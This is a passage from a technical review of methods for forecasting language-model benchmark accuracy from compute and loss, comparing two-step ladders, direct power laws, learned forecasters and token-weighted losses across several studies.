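To compare datasets across scales, the team trained 53 models on each, with up to 6.6 billion parameters, and made two-step predictions with the same formulas as the ladder. It estimated the uncertainty of these predictions by bootstrapping: it refitted the loss formula 4,000 times, each time to 53 runs drawn at random from the original 53, with repeats allowed. It also resampled the sigmoid fits and carried the variation through to the predicted accuracy. This gives a 95% interval for the accuracy at any compute budget and a probability that one dataset beats another. The intervals reflect noise in the runs, but not the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape.

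The same resampling gives intervals for the irreducible loss on each benchmark. The intervals below are for Nemotron-CC, converted from the published logarithms to bits per byte.

| Test | No selection | BETR, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.59 (0.57–0.61) | 0.57 (0.56–0.59) |
| PIQA | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) | 0.68 (0.67–0.69) |
| MMLU | 0.59 (0.37–0.69) | 0.60 (0.54–0.64) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.38 (0.29–0.54) | 0.51 (0.43–0.56) |
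| TriviaQA | 1.18 (0.06–1.42) | 1.15 (0.53–1.36) |

Less mismatch should lower the irreducible loss. The estimates for HellaSwag and PIQA fall slightly, but the estimate for ARC-Easy rises, even though BETR helped most on that test. Every pair of intervals overlaps, so these fits cannot show whether BETR lowered the offset. They show only that models reached a given accuracy with less compute. A narrow interval isn't always reliable either. For SciQ without selection, the fitted irreducible loss was practically zero across the whole interval, which is more likely a fault in the fit than a property of the questions.

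The intervals for accuracy can be much tighter than these, because errors in the constants offset each other within the range of the data.

The team also fitted a separate sigmoid for each dataset, because the relation between task loss and accuracy varied with the selection method. The Harvard models had fallen roughly on one curve per test, whatever their training data. Selecting text for its resemblance to the test may break that pattern, so a developer who selects data this way should check an old sigmoid before reusing it.

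The best amount of text to keep grew with compute. On Nemotron-CC, the fits predicted that it was best to keep the top 3% below 10²¹ operations, the top 10% around 10²² and the top 30% beyond 10²³, which is well past the largest run in the fit. On DCLM-RefinedWeb the trend was weaker, and the top 10% was still predicted to be best at 10²³. The team suggests that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text. The limit on mixtures is consistent with this, since a nearly ideal model loses little from unrelated documents as long as the relevant ones remain. Strict selection therefore mainly helps models that are far from ideal.

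## When loss does not give accuracy

Step 2 assumes that a model's task loss determines its accuracy closely enough for one fitted curve to convert loss into accuracy. Three studies give reasons to doubt this. One attributes the problem to the probabilities a model gives to the incorrect answer options, which the task loss ignores. Another found that on some tests, models stay at chance until their loss is quite low. A third found that accuracy followed a simple trend on fewer than half of 46 tests.

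### From log-likelihood to a mark

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's output on one question becomes a right or wrong mark, and measured where the link with scale weakens. The calculation starts from the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is its loss with the sign reversed. Raising e to this power gives p(correct), the probability of the answer among everything the model could have written. Most of the remaining probability goes to texts that are not options at all, so the next stage keeps only the options:

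share(correct) = p(correct) / (p(option 1) + p(option 2) + …).

The model gets the mark if no other option has a larger share.

The team tested five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it calculated the rank correlation between a model's training compute and its score, across the models or checkpoints of one family. A rank correlation of 1 means more compute always gave a better score. The table shows how many ARC-Challenge questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 at each stage.

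| Score on the question | Depends on wrong options | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | No | About 90% |
| p(correct) | No | About 90% |
| share(correct) | Yes | About 40% |
| Brier score | Yes | Little change |
| Right or wrong | Yes | Fewer still |

The first two rows agree because raising e to a power does not change the order of the models. The large drop comes when the wrong options enter the formula. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Because it also depends on the wrong options, it did not restore predictability, which researchers had hoped a smooth score would do. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

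Part of the last drop comes from how the team measured predictability, because a mark can only be 0 or 1. If seven models of increasing size answer a question wrongly and the eighth answers it correctly, the rank correlation is only 0.58, even though no larger model did worse than a smaller one. This limit does not explain the fall from 90% to 40%, since share(correct) can take any value between 0 and 1.

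### An answer that gains probability and still loses

Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and offers four cities. The probabilities below are made up, and each city counts as one token, so no correction for length is needed.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Sydney | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
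| Hobart | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on "Canberra" (nats) | 3.22 | 2.12 | 0.80 |
| share(Canberra) | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong | Right |

The medium model gives Canberra three times the probability that the small one does, so its loss is 1.1 nats lower. But it also associates Australia with Sydney much more strongly, so it gets the question wrong. A developer who knew only the losses could not have predicted the wrong answer.

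Schaeffer's team found that in real models, too, the probabilities of the correct and wrong options usually rise together as compute increases. A plausible reason is that a model learns what kind of answer a question calls for before it learns which one is correct. But for any given p(correct), the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. The model is certain to answer correctly only when p(correct) is above 50%. Below that, whether it answers correctly depends on how it divides the remaining probability.

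The team suggests fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of every question. The joint rise gives some hope that this could work, but the team did not try it and considers the wide spread a serious obstacle.

### Why a curve for the average can still work

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the effects of probability shifts among wrong answers do not cancel out, even when a benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. If a model asked for Australia's capital moves probability from Perth to Sydney, its mark changes only if one of them was close to Canberra in probability, and nothing ensures an opposite change on another question.

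This is correct, but step 2 does not need the effect to cancel. Models at every level of loss miss some questions by choosing a plausible wrong option. The small models did this too, so the fitted curve already includes the effect. The curve stays accurate if the target model misses about the same proportion of questions this way as a small model would at the same task loss. Variation in which questions it misses then adds only sampling noise, which is at most about 0.4 points on a test as long as MMLU. A systematic change would make the prediction less accurate, for example if large models chose plausible wrong options more often than small models with the same task loss.

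Bhagia and colleagues tested the OLMo 2 ladder's sigmoid directly by giving it the target models' measured losses. Across the eight tests, the average relative error in accuracy was 3.7% for the 7B model and 3.5% for the 13B. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA it was below 3%. The ladder models and the targets had the same training data and nearly the same design, which makes it more likely that they gave high probability to the same kinds of wrong option. The sigmoid's large error on WinoGrande shows that a developer has to check the relationship between loss and accuracy for each test.

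The ladder results also confirm part of the objection, because TaskCE, which includes the wrong options, gave worse forecasts than task loss on MMLU and HellaSwag.

Schaeffer's team took measurements showing that results on single questions are hard to forecast. It did not fit anything to small models and then predict a larger one, and it based its claim about whole tests on the shape of the formulas. The ladder's results are better evidence about whole tests, at least within one model family. The average curve does not help a developer who cares about a handful of particular questions.

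### Tests that stay at chance until a threshold

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted accuracy against pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They used twelve tests, one in English and one in Chinese for each of six kinds of task.

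On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then began to improve. At the same loss, models of different sizes had about the same score on every test. Du's results therefore support the idea of a shared curve, but on four tests the curve has a long flat part, where it is difficult to predict accuracy from loss.

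The team describes such a test with a formula in two pieces. If guessing counts as a score of 0 and η is the threshold, then

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where f rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on model size as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, so a model beats chance only if

N > N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

A small error in the loss threshold η greatly changes the estimated model size needed to reach it. Under the refitted Chinchilla law with unlimited data, a model needs about 0.8 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2 and about 2 billion to reach 2.1. These sizes only illustrate the sensitivity, because the threshold of 2.2 applies to Du et al.'s tokenizer and text mixture, and they warn that pretraining losses from different mixtures are not directly comparable.

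### Is the threshold real?

An earlier explanation for sudden jumps in accuracy was that accuracy is all-or-nothing, and that a smoother measure would show gradual progress. Du and colleagues checked this on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct choice also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the questions. On a test where the four letters are equally common, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each letter 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 indicate knowledge.

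They raise a similar objection to task loss. Earlier work found that the loss on wrong options falls along with the loss on correct ones for most of training, and the two separate only towards the end. A falling task loss therefore does not show that a model is learning to tell correct options from wrong ones. A sigmoid can fit this pattern because it has a flat floor at high loss, but the fit needs some models trained past the point where the two losses separate.

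All-or-nothing scoring may still explain the threshold on the mathematics tests, because Du's team tried the smoother measures only on the two examinations. A GSM8K answer requires several steps of working. If a problem takes ten steps, a model that gets each one right with a probability of 0.5 solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time, compared with 11% at 0.8 per step and 35% at 0.9. Steady progress on the steps would therefore look like a threshold in the score. Du's statistics give some evidence of this. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.98 on GSM8K but only −0.80 on MMLU. A value so close to −1 would be unlikely if GSM8K scores had been just noise at losses above the threshold, so they were probably rising slowly from near zero.

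The test format may explain part of the flat stretch on MMLU. Du's team describes the model's predictions as probabilities for the letters A to D, which suggests the multiple-choice format. Gu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model also stayed at chance for a long time in that format, while its ranked-classification score was already rising. A comparison of compute also suggests that format matters. Du's team also trained 28 smaller models, all of which scored close to chance on the four difficult tests. The largest, with 6 billion parameters and 250 billion training tokens, took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, more than the whole OLMo 2 ladder. The ladder's best models beat chance on MMLU in ranked classification with less than a quarter of that compute. The training data differed too, so format is not the only possible cause.

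Format can't explain everything either, because RACE used a similar prompt and improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues think the difference arises because MMLU is harder, since a RACE question comes with the passage that contains the answer, whereas MMLU requires a model to have learned the subject already.

### Fitting a sigmoid from above the threshold

If every small model has a loss above the threshold, all the measured points lie on the flat part of the curve. The ladder's artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy does not solve this, because a sigmoid can pass through both the flat part and that point while starting to rise anywhere between the lowest measured loss and zero.

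The resulting forecast can be wrong in either direction. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid in model size to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. It predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. Their ordinary fit for the Delphi series of models predicted too low a score on GSM8K. Every Delphi model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, but the one trained with 10²³ scored 25.9%.

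Loss did not predict that jump. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a preregistered forecast predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using runs with 1/300 of its compute. But even a nearly perfect forecast of loss in step 1 can't predict accuracy unless something determines the curve from loss to accuracy in step 2.

The Delphi developers' own small models all scored at chance, so they did as Meta had and added data points from stronger models. For tests with written answers, developers can also have a model try each problem many times and count the rare successes, but van Adrichem and colleagues point out that this takes a great deal of compute when successes are rare enough. When they gave hints to the same two Qwen2.5 models, their forecast missed the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 3 points, whereas the ordinary sigmoid had missed by 88.

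All these remedies replace missing information with an assumption, either that outside models follow the same curve or that hints act like extra scale. Anyone who has only models on the flat side of the threshold still cannot observe the threshold.

### Eighteen tests out of 46

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho went back to the 46 tests that Gadre's group had used and asked how many behave predictably. They counted a test as predictable if its score y and the validation loss x lie close to a straight line after a suitable transformation of each:

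f(y) = a·g(x) + b.

Gadre's own curve has this form, because the share of wrong answers is linear in e^(−γx). The paper gives no numerical threshold for a close fit, but it shows the plots, sorted into six groups.

| Group | What happens as loss falls | Could a sigmoid follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Scores improve along the transformed line | Usually |
| Inverse | Scores get worse | Yes, with its slope reversed |
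| Nonmonotonic | Scores change direction | No |
| Noisy | Scores improve, with a lot of scatter | Roughly |
| Trendless | No clear relation | No |
| Breakthrough | Scores stay flat, then rise steeply | Yes |

Eighteen tests, or 39%, were predictable, about as many as the 17 that Gadre's group had kept for its main average.

### Changing the validation text or the set-up

The relation between loss and accuracy also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* compares models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. It uses two tests and measures validation loss on C4 and on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

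| Test | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both kinds of model lie on the same curve | C4 models look much better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama models look better | C4 models look better |

Both columns show the same models and scores, but the first plots them against loss on C4 and the second against loss on code. RedPajama contains code and C4 is filtered web text, so models trained on RedPajama have a lower loss on code than C4 models of similar general ability. Suppose one model of each kind scores 50% on HellaSwag and both have a loss of 2.8 on C4, but the RedPajama model has a loss of 1.2 on code and the C4 model has a loss of 2.0. The two models share a point in the first plot, but in the second the C4 model has the same score at a much higher loss, which makes C4 look like the better training text.

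Here the mismatch between training text and target text also affects the loss that a developer uses as input. It does not affect a forecast for one fixed dataset, since every model then shifts in the same way, but it rules out choosing between datasets by comparing their curves on a single validation text.

The evaluation set-up can matter as much. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's models with 200 checkpoints from another project's models, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The two projects shared ten tests and some training datasets, and Lourie, Hu and Cho measured every model's loss on C4. As loss fell, accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in the other project's. BoolQ accuracy showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in the other project's, where the losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one. MMLU accuracy improved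 in both, but the trends differed in shape and noise.

According to the appendix to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, the projects used different model designs, evaluation software, prompts, formats and numbers of solved examples. Gadre's software offered fewer answer options on CommonsenseQA, which raises the score for guessing. One version of it had incorrect answers marked as correct for Social IQa, so the team left that test out of its analysis. Because several things differed at once, the comparison doesn't show which one changed the trend on CommonsenseQA. A developer can avoid most of this by evaluating the small models and the target with identical software and prompts, as Bhagia's team did.

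### What the 39% does not measure

The 39% figure describes straight-line fits from general validation loss. It is not the failure rate of Bhagia's ladder method, which uses a sigmoid and the loss on each test's own answers. The breakthrough tests count as irregular among the 46 tests, but a sigmoid fits them well if some of the models are past the rise in accuracy. Even on CommonsenseQA, where the trend changed direction in Gadre's results, the ladder's chained forecasts were within 5%.

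Even with task loss, the prediction fails on some tests, such as those where larger models do worse. If their task loss also rises, the sigmoid in step 2 may still fit, but step 1 fails because the Chinchilla formula only allows loss to fall as models and data grow. If their task loss falls while accuracy gets worse, step 2 fails. The wrong options must then be gaining probability faster than the correct one, as Sydney did.

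Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tests by how the existing results looked and did not predict any held-out model, so the 39% also does not measure how often forecasts come true. A test can follow a tidy trend among small models and depart from it later, and another may look trendless only because every model in the set has a loss above the test's threshold. The share also depends on which tests are included. The 46 tests are not a random sample of all benchmarks, and even if they were, the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 54%.

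Loss can carry information about ability even when the trend is irregular. If accuracy falls and then rises as loss improves, two models with the same loss can still have the same accuracy. Lourie and colleagues, two of whom were on the 2025 team, cite the 39% in a later study and still rely on a correspondence between perplexity and capability. This is consistent because the later study compares designs by the pretraining loss they reach, and uses the correspondence only to argue that its conclusions about loss carry over to capabilities, whatever those turn out to be. Forecasting accuracy also requires knowing the curve at a loss that no model has yet reached. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that no simple family of curves fits every test, and replaces the curve with a trained network.

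## Forecasts that drop or replace the average loss

When average loss is a poor guide to accuracy on a test, a developer can instead fit accuracy directly to compute, or combine the losses on individual tokens in a way that suits the test. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tried both approaches, and most report smaller errors than a two-step forecast. However, the two-step forecasts they compared against were often simpler than the OLMo 2 ladder, and some of the new methods need measurements from the target model itself.

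### Accuracy from compute alone

The simplest rival comes from a team at Apple. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, the team ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the team fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α,

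where C is training compute and Q is accuracy on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score:

Q = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance).

The team estimated chance accuracy on most of the multiple-choice tests from the scores of ten tiny models. These models scored 29% on ARC-Easy, a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On tests where the model writes its answer, chance accuracy is zero and Q equals the accuracy.

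The next table applies the formula to ARC-Easy, using the constants the team fitted to all its models at this ratio (α = 0.184).

| Training compute | −ln Q | Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.57 | 0.21 | 44% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.03 | 0.36 | 55% |
| 10²¹ | 0.67 | 0.51 | 65% |
| 10²² | 0.44 | 0.64 | 75% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers −ln Q by about a third. Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. This curve is steepest where Q is 1/e, or about 37%, whereas the sigmoid in two-step prediction is steepest halfway between its lower and upper limits.

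The columns of published constants seem to have the wrong headings. As labeled, the constants give an accuracy of almost 100% at any realistic budget. They give sensible results if the column headed A contains e^(−α) and the column headed α contains ln A.

To test the formula as a forecast, the team fitted it only to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and only to scores at least five points above chance. The team then used the formula to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

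| Test | Absolute error (points) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 1.6% |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 3.5% |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.7 | 7.3% |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
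| Average | 2.0 | 4.7% |

The average relative error is 1.9% on the first six tests, which are multiple-choice, and 7.5% on the other six. The second figure is higher partly because low scores inflate relative error. On LBPP, for example, an error of 1.5 points is a relative error of 13.4%.

The team also tried a formula with six constants that allows one bend in the curve. It did better on six of the twelve tests and worse on the other six, so the extra constants gave no clear benefit.

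For comparison, the team used the same models to make two-step forecasts, which predict the loss on the correct answers from compute and then predict accuracy from that loss.

| Method | Relative error | Absolute error (points) | Typical misfit on the fitted models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in compute | 2.0% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Power law with one bend | 2.7% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Two steps, straight line in step 2 | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
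| Two steps, sigmoid in step 2 | 6.4% | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the errors for the two direct methods equal their averages over only five tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The comparison therefore seems to leave out every test with written answers.

The Apple team attributes the larger two-step errors to step-1 errors growing in step 2, which may be part of the explanation. But the last column shows that the two-step curves also matched the small models less closely, so they had a problem even before extrapolation. In describing these fits, the team mentions neither the intermediate checkpoints nor the artificial point at zero loss that Bhagia's team used to stabilize its sigmoid, so this may have been a weak version of the two-step method.

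### Why one step was enough here

The ladder's single-step fit did slightly worse than its two-step fit. This seems to contradict Apple's result, but the two experiments differed in nearly every factor that affects how hard a single-step fit is.

| | OLMo 2 ladder, single step | Apple power law |
|---|---|---|
| Constants per test | 7 | 2 |
| Tokens per parameter, fitted models | 20 to 200 | 20 |
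| Tokens per parameter, target | 573 for the 7B model | 20 |
| Largest fitted model | 1.3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Target's compute relative to the largest fitted run | About 80 times (7B), 200 times (13B) | Up to 6.7 times |
| Average relative error | 6.8% (7B), 7.1% (13B) | 4.7% |

Bhagia's team fit seven constants to sixteen accuracies, while Apple's team fit only two, using a larger set of models that included much stronger ones. Two constants are enough because the ratio is fixed, so the formula doesn't have to separate the effects of size and data.

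Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, worked out when compute alone can replace model size and data in a forecast. Suppose −ln Q is the sum of a size term with exponent β and a data term with exponent γ. If developers split compute optimally between size and data, the sum becomes a single power of compute with exponent βγ/(β + γ).

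Apple's fits agree with this. When the team fitted size and data separately, with

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β,

the two exponents for HellaSwag were 0.71 and 0.45. The rule then predicts an exponent of 0.275 for compute, and the direct fit gave 0.287.

A departure from the best split multiplies both sides' advantage away. In the notation of Schaeffer and colleagues, a model with r times the best number of parameters for its compute has a reducible part that is larger by the factor

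Φ = (γ·r^(−β) + β·r^γ)/(β + γ).

With both exponents at 0.4, a model that is a third of the best size and trained on three times as much text has a Φ of 1.10, which is equivalent to wasting 37% of the compute. A formula that uses only compute cannot represent this waste.

At fixed compute, changing the ratio of training tokens to parameters can change accuracy by a few points. Apple's formula with N and D predicts about 77% on HellaSwag for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter. With the same compute at 160 tokens per parameter, it predicts about 74%.

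Apple's results show that forecasting is harder when the ratio of tokens to parameters varies. The team fitted the formula with N and D to models with 10 to 80 tokens per parameter, and held out every run with 160 tokens per parameter or more than 6 × 10²¹ operations. The average relative error on the held-out runs was 6.4%, close to the ladder's 6.8%, although the tests were different. The absolute error was only 1.8 points.

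How far a forecast extrapolates may matter less than the table suggests. When the team lowered the compute limit for the fitted models, in some cases to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, the power law's error stayed fairly low on most tests. The two-step fits had to include much larger models before their errors were reliably below 10%. At the lowest limit, the largest model used more than 600 times as much compute as any model in the fit. But the error at each limit is an average over all the models above it, and many of those are much closer to the limit.

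The choice of tests also favours Apple's method, because the twelve exclude MMLU, on which the ladder's single-step forecast did much worse than its two-step forecast. On HellaSwag, the ladder's single-step forecast had a smaller error than Apple's power law. Neither team tried both methods under the other's conditions, so the results support a direct fit for a nearby target model at a fixed ratio, but do not show which method is better for a distant, over-trained one.

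The formula also assumes that accuracy eventually reaches 100%, although some benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions. Adding a constant to the right-hand side allows for a lower ceiling. This cut the relative error from 1.9% to 0.3% on PIQA and from 3.7% to 1.0% on HellaSwag, with fitted ceilings of 90% and 91%. But on WebQS, where all the fitted models were still far from a perfect score, the fitted ceiling was 51%, which the team considers unlikely.

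The constants are also specific to one training mixture. When the team trained a second series of models on C4 alone, the formula fitted eight tests well, but scores on mathematics and programming stayed near chance.

### A network in place of a formula

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* does without a formula. Its authors trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to continue an accuracy curve from the first part of a training run. The network takes two kinds of input:

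- the accuracies measured so far, with the amount of compute between one measurement and the next
- the probability that the language model currently gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text

Using differences in compute instead of total compute makes runs of different sizes comparable. Token probabilities preserve information about how the loss is spread across tokens, which averaging removes. For example, two models can have the same average loss even if one is moderately wrong on every token and the other is nearly perfect on most tokens and very wrong on a few.

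NeuNeu has 19.5 million parameters and makes a forecast in seconds on a laptop processor. It outputs the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the future accuracy. The 50th is the forecast, and the others show how uncertain it is.

The researchers trained NeuNeu on data from DataDecide, a public collection of training runs. They used six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, on 24 datasets, which gave 144 runs and 9,504 accuracy curves. They randomly deleted checkpoints from these curves so that NeuNeu would learn to handle missing measurements.

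In the test, NeuNeu received the first 20% of each new run and predicted the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that predicts accuracy from average validation loss. The 66 tasks are the 57 subjects of MMLU and nine other benchmarks, so MMLU largely determines the average. The table gives the average errors in points, including those of a constant forecast, which predicts a task's average accuracy in the training runs.

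| Test | Constant | Logistic curve | Network with past accuracies only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Over all 66 tasks, the constant forecast is off by about 4.1 points, so the logistic curve is only a little more accurate.

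The researchers gave the logistic curve a large advantage by supplying the true future loss, which made it a two-step forecast with a perfect first step. But they fitted one curve per task to runs on 24 different datasets, whereas Gadre's group had found that each dataset needs its own curve when the input is general validation loss. The curve also did not use the accuracies already measured in the run it was predicting. A ladder for a single dataset, with task loss as the intermediate quantity, would have been a stronger baseline.

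A network that received only past accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve, and adding token probabilities supplied the other 10%. A version that received average probabilities instead did no better than past accuracies alone, and on HellaSwag its error was twice as large. Token-level losses contain information that averaging removes, but a run's own early scores improve the forecast much more.

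NeuNeu also worked on models unlike those it was trained on, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with recurrent layers. The logistic curve's error on such models was about four times its error on familiar datasets. NeuNeu's forecasts for 13 tasks withheld from its training were still better than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. The range between its 10th and 90th percentile forecasts contained 77.6% of the measured accuracies, close to the intended 80%. Given the start of two runs with different settings, NeuNeu identified the one with the better final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve.

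NeuNeu can't forecast accuracy before training starts, because it requires the first fifth of the target model's own run. For the OLMo 2 7B model, that fifth would take about six times the compute of the whole ladder. Like the ladder team's forecasts for the multiple-choice format, NeuNeu can only help a developer decide whether to finish a run.

### Weighting tokens by what they test

A developer can also keep the two-step structure but replace the plain average loss with a weighted one. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) observed that open models with the same average loss can have clearly different scores on MMLU and BBH. They suspected that a plain average gives too much weight to tokens unrelated to the skill being measured.

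Suppose a text describes people swapping coloured balls. Most of its words are routine, but some name the ball a person now holds, and a model must track the swaps to predict those. The losses and weights below are invented.

| | Share of tokens | Weight | Model X, loss | Model Y, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine words | 80% | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Words that depend on the swaps | 20% | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
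| Plain average | | | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The plain average cannot distinguish the two models, while the weighted sum shows that Y is better at following the swaps.

Ge and colleagues don't choose the weights by hand. They take a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, freeze it, and add a single trainable layer that gives each token a weight. Training repeats three steps:

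1. The layer assigns a weight to every token in 550 texts, most of them sampled from the benchmarks.
2. A standard fitting routine finds the sigmoid that best converts the models' weighted losses into their benchmark scores.
3. The layer's parameters change slightly to reduce the remaining error in the scores.

Because the models have different tokenizers, the team first spreads each token's loss evenly over its characters, then sums the character losses into a common set of tokens. The whole procedure takes one to three hours on one GPU for most benchmarks.

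The team learned the weights from 38 smaller open models, used larger ones to select the best version, and tested it on ten other models, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. The paper reports mean squared errors. The table gives their square roots, which are in percentage points.

| Test | Weighted loss | Plain average loss | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
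| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

The weights reduced the error by a factor of about three to five on every test except HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better.

The poor results in the last column seem to conflict with the Harvard experiments, in which models trained on different datasets fell on roughly the same curve of accuracy against task loss. Ge's team attributes the poor results to differences in training data. The test format, which was not a problem for the Harvard models, is another likely cause. Llama-2-7B scored only 29% on HellaSwag in this evaluation, close to chance, which suggests that the models had to choose a letter. Unlike the Harvard set, this list also mixes pretrained models with chat models, whose fine-tuning may change their losses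 and their ability to follow a format by different amounts.

All these errors are for step 2 alone, because the team used the large models' measured losses. The chained error would probably be larger. The weights also depend on the models used to learn them. A layer with so many parameters can easily overfit to 38 models, so the results on the ten unseen models matter most.

In a second experiment, the team trained two series of its own models on different mixtures of the same sources. They added the first 50,000 steps of both series to the data for learning the weights. They then used one series to select the best version and predicted the scores of the other. The mean squared error corresponds to an error of about one point. As with NeuNeu, this accuracy depended on having data from the beginning of the run.

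### When the model writes its answer

Ranked classification works only if a test supplies options. When a model writes a program or solves a mathematics problem, there is no list of wrong answers to compare, and a program or an answer key determines whether the result is right. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If s of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

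pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is 19%.

OpenAI forecast pass rates a year before the first two-step studies appeared. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, the company fitted a power law to smaller models in its GPT-4 report (2023) and extrapolated it over a factor of 1,000 in compute to predict GPT-4's mean log pass rate on HumanEval. The average followed a smooth trend, although performance on some individual problems fell and then rose, or rose and then fell.

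The mean log pass rate differs from the logarithm of the mean pass rate. If a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, its average pass rate is about 25%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 5%, because the harder problem has much more influence. Progress on hard problems therefore shows up earlier in the mean log pass rate, but this measure does not translate directly into the score that developers normally publish.

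Schaeffer and colleagues took the logarithm of the average instead and compared three formulas for −ln(pass@k). They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including partly trained checkpoints, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They forecast the performance of the finished 12-billion-parameter model, which took about 2.2 × 10²² operations to train.

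| Input | Formula for −ln(pass@k) | Must be measured on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | E + c/C^α | Nothing |
| Size and data | E + n/N^β + d/D^γ | Nothing |
| Reference likelihood | E + K·(−ln G)^κ | G |

G is the average probability the model gives to the benchmark's reference solutions. It replaces task loss, but it covers the whole written solution, not just the final answer. Xiao's group had earlier used the loss on written-out reasoning in a similar way.

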